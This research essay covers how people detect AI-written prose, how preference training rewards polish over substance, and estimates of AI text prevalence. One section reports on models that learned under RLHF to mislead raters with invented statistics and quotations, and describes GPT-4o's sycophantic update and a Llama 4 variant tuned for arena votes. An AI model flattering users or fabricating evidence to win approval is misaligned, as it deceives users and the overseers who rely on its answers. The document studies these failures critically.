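Outside lab experiments, people describe AI style confidently but contradict one another. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from high-school and university students in Vermont and the 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026 on pages they suspected of containing AI text. The editors gave a reason in about half of the notices.

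Over 90% of the students thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some said AI writing was flowery and full of advanced words, while others said it was plain. Some looked for mistakes, and others for their absence. One student described AI prose as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors.

The students and the Wikipedia editors disagreed most sharply about opinion and feeling. Students thought AI text was too neutral, while editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues explain this by what each group expects. People expect a classmate's message, but not an encyclopedia article, to show that the writer cares, so each group suspects AI when a text breaks that group's norm. Complaints such as "too detailed" and "overly friendly" fit this explanation. Both groups may also be right about the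 AI text they see, because a chatbot can hedge on a moral question and then describe a village museum in promotional language. The study did not test whether any of the suspicions were correct, and three editors placed about 70% of the notices.

Some readers now use "AI-generated" to mean "formulaic". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, gives examples of reviewers who applied the term to books that could not contain text from a language model.

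Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested folk theories on much longer texts. They gave 15 keen fiction readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, about 8,000 words each. Each reader read two openings, both in the published English translation and in a version by AI agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, and in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of short passages. But they correctly identified the AI version in only 17 of the 30, and eight of their 20 high-confidence guesses were wrong.

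The researchers sorted the reasons readers gave, and a reader could give more than one.

| Reason for thinking a version was the AI's | Right guesses that used it | Wrong guesses that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 8 | 9 |
| Poor sentence flow or grammar | 7 | 4 |
| Overly literal translation | 6 | 3 |
| Folk theories about AI | 5 | 5 |
| Voice and emotional tone | 2 | 5 |

Readers' folk theories included that AI avoids swearing and that the em dash is "a classic sign of AI". One reader preferred the human translation but still attributed it to AI because of its dashes. Readers guessed better when they cited something concrete, especially odd scene dividers or paragraph breaks that made the story hard to follow. These differences are only suggestive, since there were just 30 guesses.

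Readers who take dashes as a sign of AI writing are partly right. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes how certain models overuse them, and suggests that these models may have learned a habit of marking structure from training text full of headings and bullet points, which persists as dashes when they are told to write plain prose. But novelists and their translators use dashes too, so dashes are a poor guide to who wrote a piece of fiction.

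The readers' guesses matched their preferences much more closely than they matched any of these reasons. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers guessed that a human had written the version they preferred, including all 11 in which they preferred the AI's. Either they took good writing as a sign of a human author, or they liked a text more because they believed a human had written it.

Readers of health advice relied on warmth to guess who wrote it. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, showed 252 people in Britain three replies each to questions about diabetes or back pain. Verified medical professionals on Reddit had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an old model, the others. Half of the people had the condition or lived with someone who did, and half received training with annotated examples of AI text. Neither experience of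 the condition nor training improved accuracy.

Accuracy varied by topic. On average, people judged 2.02 of three replies correctly when the subject was back pain, but only 1.42 when it was diabetes, slightly worse than guessing. The AI's diabetes replies may have been harder to identify because they seemed more emotional and personal. Twenty-nine people commented on the emotion in them, compared with one for the AI's back pain replies, and 13 found them personal, compared with two for back pain. One person described "a closeness and a certain intimacy to the language used". However, the study used only three questions on each condition, so one or two unusually warm replies could account for much of the gap.

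A model can make up a personal history as easily as it can write warmly. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines the personal stories in replies to people who care for someone with dementia. Some replies come from other caregivers, and some from three models that the researchers had prompted to answer like a peer, though no model has been in a caregiver's situation.

### What skilled readers look for

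The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues, who caught over 90% of the AI articles in their first batch, paid attention to vocabulary, grammar and tone, as the non-experts did, but their rules were more exact. The non-experts suspected any "fancy" or uncommon word, whereas the experts knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". The experts also knew that people make more mistakes than AI, as the profiles from dating and freelancing sites had shown, while the non-experts believed the opposite.

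The non-experts took neutral prose as a sign of AI, so they mistook many human journalists' articles for AI writing. The experts looked for formulaic sentences and vague, optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains".

Experts judge by features that models produce more often than people do, while non-experts judge by features that merely seem machine-like, such as long words or a flat tone. It's hard to learn the difference without reading many texts whose author is already known, as people who edit AI drafts do.

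### Why a good cue stops working

A cue is useful only while it is more common in AI text than in human text. Suppose a word appears in 20 of every 100 AI texts and 2 of every 100 human texts. In an equal mix of AI and human texts, 20 of every 22 that contain the word are AI-written, or about 91%.

If a new model uses the word half as often, the share of texts containing it that are AI-written falls to 10 of 12, or 83%. If some users then delete the word from their AI drafts, so that it remains in only 6 of every 100, the share falls to 6 of 8, or 75%. If people also start to use the word themselves, and it appears in 4 of every 100 human texts, the share falls to 6 of 10, or 60%, which is only a little better than a coin toss.

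New models bring new habits, and o1-Pro's slang and contractions misled one of Russell's experts. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from the main conference on human–computer interaction, going back to 1982. Words that earlier research had linked to AI, such as "delve", spiked around 2024 and then faded. The papers' prose had begun to grow denser before anyone could have used a chatbot to write it, so a change in style alone does not show that AI caused it.

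Authors may also avoid words that could give them away. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in research abstracts after researchers identified them as signs of AI use in March and April 2024. "Significant" kept becoming more common, perhaps because it is too ordinary to attract suspicion. The timing suggests that some authors were removing words they had heard were signs of AI use. But a change in the models could also have made these words rarer, and word counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

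Publishing a list of signs of AI writing also helps people avoid them. An ordinary user could tell a model to avoid the signs on Wikipedia's public page, as Russell and colleagues did with their experts' guidebook. Wikipedia's editors have kept finding new signs. In the reasons that Morgenstern and colleagues coded, the number of different signs grew by about half each time the total mentions doubled.

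In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons the editors gave in their notices named a feature of the writing, but by September 2026 fewer than 20% did. Most editors instead pointed to outside pages, chiefly a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Someone who reads such a notice learns that others suspect the page, but often not what made them suspicious.

Speech is the best place to check whether people are picking up AI phrasing, because a model may have drafted any given piece of writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies", abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT by estimating how often people would have used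 the words without it.

Some podcasts and many talks follow scripts that AI may have helped write, so *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) used only unscripted conversation, about 11 million words from before ChatGPT's release and 11 million from after. It tracked 34 words associated with AI, all formal or academic and so unlikely in casual talk, and it too found a shift towards AI's vocabulary. The recordings came from popular American podcasts on science and technology, whose speakers have probably read more AI text than most people. Among such speakers, at least, "delve" is no longer good evidence that AI chose the word.

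## Does readers' approval show that AI prose is good?

Readers who can't tell AI prose from human prose often like it just as much, and some like it more. Their approval is good evidence of quality only if it depends on substance. Long before ChatGPT, psychologists had shown that people also approve of lively delivery, grand vocabulary and scientific-sounding detail even when there is little substance. Developers now train chatbots partly on readers' approval, so this training can reward the same superficial qualities.

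### Approval without substance before chatbots

For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They had coached him to fill the hour with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to speak warmly and with jokes. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers attended, and 44 other professionals watched a recording. Most answers on an eight-question form were favourable, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

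The researchers did not compare the lecture with an ordinary one or test what the audience had learned. In later experiments, an actor gave a lecture in a lively or flat manner, with more or less content, and students rated it and then took a test. *Educational Seduction* (Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, 1982) pooled these experiments and found that a lively manner raised ratings substantially but test scores only slightly, while more content raised test scores substantially but ratings only slightly.

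Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated it favourably. But when Peer and Babad asked them directly, the students did not think they had learned anything, though they had enjoyed themselves. The favourable ratings therefore held up, but not the claim that a charming speaker can make people believe they have learned something.

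Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 2008) wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 findings from psychology, then a second version of each explanation that also mentioned the brain without adding anything. The bad explanations often just restated the finding. Readers generally preferred the good explanations, but people without expertise found the bad ones much more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, while experts in neuroscience did not. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect with text in 2015. The related claim that pictures of brains make an article more convincing has weaker support. Michael and colleagues found almost no effect in a series of experiments in 2013.

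Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, asked people to rate sentences with no substance. Websites had generated the sentences by stringing impressive words together at random, as in "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the sentences averaged about 2.6, and roughly a quarter of participants gave them an average above 3. People who did better on reasoning tests gave lower ratings. Plain statements, such as one observing that most people enjoy some sort of music, scored well below the random sentences.

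Craig Dalton objected in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (2016) that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence nobody meant, as people do when they meditate on a paradox. Pennycook and colleagues answered that this doesn't change how the sentence came about. Dalton has a point about the reader's experience, but if the reader supplies the meaning, a high rating doesn't show that the sentence had any. Other researchers have since obtained similar ratings in several countries. Some participants may have given high ratings because they assumed an experimenter would not show them nonsense.

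Some kinds of impressive wording don't win approval. In *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity*, Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) took application essays for graduate school and replaced many of the words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. Readers might have been reacting to misused words rather than long ones, so he also simplified a dissertation abstract full of long words. Readers then thought its author more intelligent. Even specialists prefer plain wording. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) found in *Even lawyers do not like legalese* that lawyers rated plain-English contracts as better overall and no less enforceable.

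Oppenheimer proposed that people judge a text and its author more favourably when the text is easy to read. Chatbots write easy prose by default, so some of the approval they get probably comes from that ease. Ease is a real benefit to readers, but a text with little to say can also be easy to read.

### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

Annotators in a study by Wang and colleagues could usually tell AI text from human text. Their roughly 5,000 recorded preferences split evenly between the two, but when they could not clearly identify the source, they strongly tended to prefer the AI version. All 19 worked or studied in language technology, so inexperience doesn't explain this preference. They may have overlooked the AI texts' lack of concrete detail, or the models may have written the hard-to-identify texts, such as Wikipedia-style articles, better than the rest.

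In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) varied the text and the stated author separately. They sent 366 people in 11 African and Asian countries a blog post about a study of food systems. Some received a post written by researchers and others one written by GPT-4, with a true or false statement about who wrote it. The readers, over 80% of whom had at least a master's degree, rated ten qualities of the post, such as tone, length and clarity, from 0 to 4.

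When readers thought a person had written the posts, they rated GPT-4's posts 5% to 6% lower than human ones. Attaching an AI label to a human post made no reliable difference. A truthful AI label on an AI post raised its rating enough to make up the difference. These results are statistically weak, mostly significant only at the 10% level. The label was also reassuring, because it stated that a team of researchers had used AI, checked the result and taken full responsibility for it.

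GPT-4's posts averaged 20 words a sentence, against 27 in the human posts, and scored about two school years lower on a standard readability formula. Yet readers who thought GPT-4's posts were human work rated them as harder to understand. These readers also gave them lower marks for visual presentation, although the researchers had made the layout identical. People seem to have let their overall impression influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. A high score for clarity may therefore mean only that the reader liked the text.

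In *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, readers rated short stories by ChatGPT as better and more absorbing than stories by human authors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Readers were told, sometimes falsely, whether a person or ChatGPT had written their story, and they gave any story higher ratings when they believed it was by a person.

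However, three human stories and three AI stories are a very small sample of fiction, no matter how many people read them. One weak human story could produce much of the difference. Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler used 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students. Their 380 readers found the two groups equally novel and entertaining, but found the AI stories less absorbing. The AI stories had no advantage even though the human ones were by students rather than professional writers.

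In experiments that change only the label, readers consistently rate writing lower when told that AI wrote it. Justin Berg and colleagues found this with ChatGPT's poems and stories in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, as PsyPost reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Berg told the University of Michigan, in *Lit bots beware*, that nothing the team tried reliably reduced the effect, including presenting the AI as a collaborator. University of Florida researchers had already found, according to the university's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), that ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, and that readers marked down any story labelled as AI, even if a person had written it.

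Ratings also take little effort to give. Abel and Johnson asked readers who had finished the first half of an AI-generated story how much of their pay they would give up, and how long they would work on a dull transcription task, to read the rest. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it lower, but they would give up about as much money and time to finish it as readers who believed a person had written it.

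However, research by Tuhin Chakrabarty on more than 14,000 self-published books found that those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others, according to Holloway in *News Summary*. These sales may not reflect readers' opinions of the prose, though, because buyers mostly choose a book before reading it, and an author who puts less effort into the writing may also put less into the cover and marketing.

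In one study, whether readers agreed more with people or with AI depended on the question. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants short justifications for decisions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5 models, which are now very old. Participants agreed more with the human answers when nothing moral was at stake, by 0.58 standard deviations. They agreed more with the AI's answers, by 0.49 standard deviations, in dilemmas that required harming someone in person, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others.

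Participants in that study also guessed who had written each answer, and they agreed more with answers they thought a human had written, by 0.31 to 0.67 standard deviations depending on the kind of question. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so the difference is not a label effect. Some people may have disagreed with an answer first and then attributed it to a machine, much as most of the readers of translated novels attributed whichever version they preferred to a human.

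| Study | Text | Effect when AI wrote it | Effect when readers thought AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenan and colleagues | Research blogs | 5–6% lower | No reliable change for human posts, higher for AI posts |
| *Bot or not* | Short stories | Higher | Lower |
| Malecki and colleagues | Short stories | Same for novelty and entertainment, less absorbing | Not tested |
| Garcia and colleagues | Moral justifications | 0.49 SD higher in personal dilemmas, 0.58 SD lower where nothing moral was at stake | 0.31–0.67 SD lower (readers' own guesses) |

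Readers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a text don't generally prefer either kind. Where they do prefer the AI's writing, these experiments don't show whether they were responding to what it said or how it said it, because the human and AI texts differed in both.

### How training turns approval into polish

Chatbots please readers partly because developers train them to. In preference training, people, or a model that imitates them, see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, and training gradually shifts it toward the kind that scores highly. A penalty usually keeps it from changing too much.

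The reward model turns choices into scores through a logistic function. If answer A has score *s*(A) and answer B has score *s*(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. The procedure uses no information about why people made those choices.

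Suppose that raters, without meaning to, score an answer by its quality plus half its polish, each on a ten-point scale. Answer A has quality 5 and polish 9, so it scores 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Answer B has quality 6 and polish 5, so it scores 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. The raters choose A, the worse answer, about 73% of the time. If they ignored polish, they would choose B about 73% of the time.

Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they share the same leaning. A majority of five independent raters would choose A about 88% of the time. The reward model would correctly learn that people prefer A, and training would move the language model towards answers like A.

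When a language model is trained on readers' ratings, how much its polish and quality improve depends on how easily it can change each one. Suppose raters value a point of quality twice as much as a point of polish, but the model's answers to a request vary a lot in polish (a standard deviation of 2 points) and little in quality (0.5), because it has either learned the relevant facts or hasn't. If the two vary independently, polish accounts for 80% of the variation in score. Answers that score one standard deviation above average will then be about 1.8 points more polished but only 0.2 points better in quality, so training will mostly increase polish.

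This effect has limits. Once all the answers are equally polished, readers' preferences depend on quality again. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a pleasant tone doesn't improve the score. But condolence letters and progress reports have no answer key, so developers depend more on readers' approval when training models to write them.

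### Length and formatting

The best-known record of such choices comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its rankings use the same logistic formula. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, added style to the equation. The log-odds that A beats B became

(strength of A − strength of B) + *b*₁ × (difference in length) + *b*₂ × (difference in headings) + …,

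with further terms for bold text and lists. Longer answers won more votes, and length mattered far more than any of the formatting. Once the researchers had controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

Treating all length as style may overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more. The correction removes that advantage along with any gained from padding.

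Tuning a model for approval can greatly change its ranking. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena with long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version that Meta released to the public ranked around thirtieth when the site added it.

Length also affects reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined preference training on three datasets and found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, the trained model improved about as much on the usual automatic evaluation. This suggests that the evaluation, like the training, favors longer answers.

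An assertive tone can also hide mistakes. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that were more or less assertive, then compared the errors that paid raters noticed with those found by more careful checking. The raters tended to underestimate the number of factual errors in assertive answers.

### Approval that rises without correctness

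Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training can raise approval without changing how often the answers are correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the training described above. They used two tasks in which they could check every answer. In one, a small model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for that task and another with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena.

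Thirty-five readers with relevant experience judged the model's arguments from before and after training. They had three minutes and could consult the story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed in any setup.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
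|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The untrained model had often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented statistics and quotations that supported its choice. With the task-specific reward, readers judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly, which is worse than chance. The programs became harder to read but more often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote.

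Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

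Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setup with a newer model, full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall. They did not repeat the part with human readers or retrain the programming model, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary practice.

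The evidence still supports the narrower claim that readers with the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue well. Training made the model more accurate when it could find the right answer, but otherwise it could only get better at sounding right. A model that has lost most of the story is in much the same position as a chatbot asked for a progress report on a project it has been told nothing about.

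Outside the laboratory, approval has also misled a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

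### The case that readers are right

Readers' approval is still some evidence of quality. In the Dr Fox experiments, more content raised ratings a little, and in Weisberg's, people without expertise preferred good explanations to bad ones. Raters in the worked example care more about quality than polish. Most people who choose a chatbot's explanation over a muddled human one are probably choosing sensibly.

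Organisation also helps make a text useful. Readers spend less time searching when the main point is in the first sentence and the exceptions are in a list. Headings can make an empty memo look better than it is, but they also help people use a manual. A busy reader may give up on a paragraph that takes three readings. Good human editors organise text in these ways too, and this isn't considered deceptive.

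Models may also give better-informed or more thorough answers than the people they are compared with. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 health questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know which reply was which preferred the chatbot's in 79% of evaluations. Its replies averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors, who were volunteers writing in their spare time. The evaluators may have rewarded length, but a worried patient might well want a longer reply. The study did not systematically check whether the advice was accurate, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies were better or only longer.

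David Markowitz's *From complexity to clarity* (2024) looked beyond preference to comprehension. It compared summaries of scientific papers that GPT-4 wrote for the public with the researchers' own summaries. GPT-4's were simpler, and people who read them understood the science better and could describe it more concretely and in more detail. The easier text was also better here, at least for readers who wanted the gist.

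### Measuring what readers learn and which errors they catch

Researchers would have to measure something other than approval to tell the two explanations apart. If AI prose is better, its readers should know more afterwards than readers of the human version. If readers are responding to its polish, they should like the AI version more without learning more, and they should miss more of its mistakes.

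| Measure | If the AI text is better | If readers reward polish |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Higher | Higher |
| Questions answered correctly without the text | More | No more |
| Planted errors noticed | As many, or more | Fewer |

Both could be true of the same text, and a researcher could estimate how much each contributes by varying them separately, as Weisberg did with explanations and neuroscience language. Each text would need four versions, with either accurate content or planted errors, in either plain or polished prose. The polished versions would have to make the same claims as the plain ones, which is hard because rewording a sentence often changes what it claims.

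Experiments on teaching show why researchers shouldn't ask readers how much they learned. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues filmed a lecturer giving the same short explanation twice, once fluently and once hunched over notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as those who saw the other, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

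Counting the errors readers miss requires knowing the right answers, which is easier in programming. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a site where programmers help one another. They found that 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Twelve programmers who compared some of these answers with human ones preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, often because they were thorough and well phrased, and overlooked the errors in them 39% of the time. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but the method would work just as well on them.

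The questions used to test learning need equal care, and have to come from what the reader needed to know, such as whether the library is open at seven on Thursday. If a researcher wrote them from the library notice in the opening section, they could ask whether early feedback had been positive, and everyone who had read the notice would get full marks, whether or not they had learned the opening hours.

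## How much of what people read is now written by AI?

By December 2025, about 89% of new open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI use. In summer 2025, AI wrote some or all of about one in eleven articles on American newspaper sites. Nobody has a single figure for everything people read, and the figures for different kinds of text are hard to compare because some researchers count only text written entirely by AI, while others count any text where AI was used.

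Most readers can't recognise AI prose, so researchers look for statistical traces in large collections of text. Some count words that suddenly became common, some work out which mixture of human and AI writing would produce the observed word frequencies, and some run a detector on each text.

### Counting words that suddenly became common

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) studied word use in 15.1 million abstracts on PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They projected how often each word would appear in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with the word's actual frequency. They adapted this method from epidemiologists, who estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

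"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", already a common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If nothing else explains that rise, at least 5.2% of abstracts were written or edited with a language model. New research topics are unlikely to explain it. The words that surged in earlier years, such as "zika" and "lockdown", were mostly nouns for things that scientists had begun to study, while almost all of those that surged in 2024 were style words, two thirds of them verbs.

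Searching for any of several words, rather than just one, raises the minimum estimate of AI use. Kobak and colleagues got 13.4% from a group of ten common words and 13.6% from a separate group of 291 rare ones, and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

The true share could be much higher, because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and others would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second problem. They expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did. The extra 17 points can only have come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so the minimum is

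(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.25, or 25%.

They then widened the group of words until nearly every AI-edited paper should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. For full papers, the minimum was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025 alone.

The calculation depends on how people would have written without AI, which nobody can observe. To compare countries, the researchers used one fixed list of words, and 95% of all papers from 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimate of 68% AI use implies that about 84% of papers would have contained one without AI. If scientists had picked up these words from their reading, so that 90% of purely human papers now contained one, the same data would give an AI share of 50%.

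*Model Misalignment and Language Change* found words common in AI writing spreading in unscripted talk, so people do pick them up. This can raise the estimated share of AI-edited papers, while authors lower it by deleting words that might reveal their use of AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct AI editing. Their method recovered the correct share to within two percentage points on simulated papers, but the simulation kept human vocabulary fixed, so it doesn't show how much changes in people's own word choice affect the estimate.

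A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley provides better support, as over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Others object to estimating AI use from changes in vocabulary. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that lexical change "is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence".

### Estimating the mixture

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 6% of AI texts, and in 2% of the texts in some collection. If a share *a* of the collection is AI-written, then

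2% = (1 − *a*) × 1% + *a* × 6%,

which gives *a* = 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. A researcher who only counted words would see a rise of one point and conclude that AI wrote at least 1% of the texts. The mixture method gets from 1% to 20% by using an extra piece of information, the rate at which AI uses the word. Researchers obtain that rate by having a model write or rewrite texts of the same kind, and then fit many words at once.

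The estimate can be badly wrong if either rate is wrong. If the AI that people actually used put the word in only 3% of its texts, the share would be 50%. If human writers had come to use it in 1.5% of theirs, the share would be 11%. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams applied the method to the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. They attribute the gap to the teams' different prompts and models.

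In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured AI text in company press releases, LinkedIn job adverts, press releases from United Nations country teams, and complaints that Americans sent to the federal consumer finance regulator. They used a method they had developed for peer reviews.

| Text | Latest data | Estimated AI share |
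|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% |
| Consumer complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| UN press releases | July–September 2024 | 13.7% |
| Job adverts by small firms | October 2023 | about 5–10% |
| All job adverts | October 2023 | about 3–4% |

The researchers tested the method on collections they made with known shares of AI text. It overestimated the share in complaints and press releases by about two or three percentage points. For example, it gave 17.1% when 15% of the complaint text was AI-written, so the true figure for complaints in the table is probably nearer 16%. The researchers still regard their figures as minimums because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily.

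These percentages are shares of sentences, so they don't show how many documents contain AI text. For 100 press releases of 20 sentences each, the estimate would be 25% whether a model wrote 25 releases entirely or rewrote five sentences in each of the 100.

AI use grew more slowly in all these texts from late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that the people willing to use AI may already have been using it, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Estimates for biomedical papers kept rising for two more years, which gives some support to the second explanation.

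The complaints also show why the spread of AI text is a poor measure of how much low-quality AI writing there is. AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere). Someone who struggles to write a formal letter may benefit from a chatbot's draft, as long as it includes the facts of the dispute.

### Running a detector on each text

Because a detector labels individual texts, researchers can use it to compare newspapers or topics. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier test of expert readers. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human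 and AI writing, a total of 9.1%.

Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, is one of the affiliations listed on the audit, so outside checks matter. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. In the audit, it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. GPTZero, a rival detector, matched 98.4% of a sample of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI-generated" ones. Russell and colleagues think the two programs treat mixed texts differently. The audit provides less evidence about how much AI text Pangram missed.

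AI use varied widely. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, compared with 8% of those in English. It flagged weather reports especially often. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were guests, such as politicians and executives, and regular columnists almost never used AI.

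In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven authors disclosed any use of AI. The researchers also checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones.

AI text also gets into articles that reporters write themselves. In a California paper's story about planting trees on school grounds, the detector classified the article as human-written but a quotation in it as AI-written. The researchers think the person quoted probably sent the quotation to the reporter.

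These figures describe what newspapers publish, and people don't read all newspapers equally. If larger papers made up half of all newspaper reading, for example, the AI share of what people read would be about 5.5%, compared with 9.1% of articles published.

### New web pages, social media posts and books

Estimates for the open web are higher and less certain. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Doležal et al., 2026) estimates that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a search-marketing company, reported in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of new online articles, but that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's results. Like the newspaper figures, this suggests that AI text makes up less of what people read than of what is online. Graphite's estimate relies on a detector from Surfer,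 a company that sells AI writing tools.

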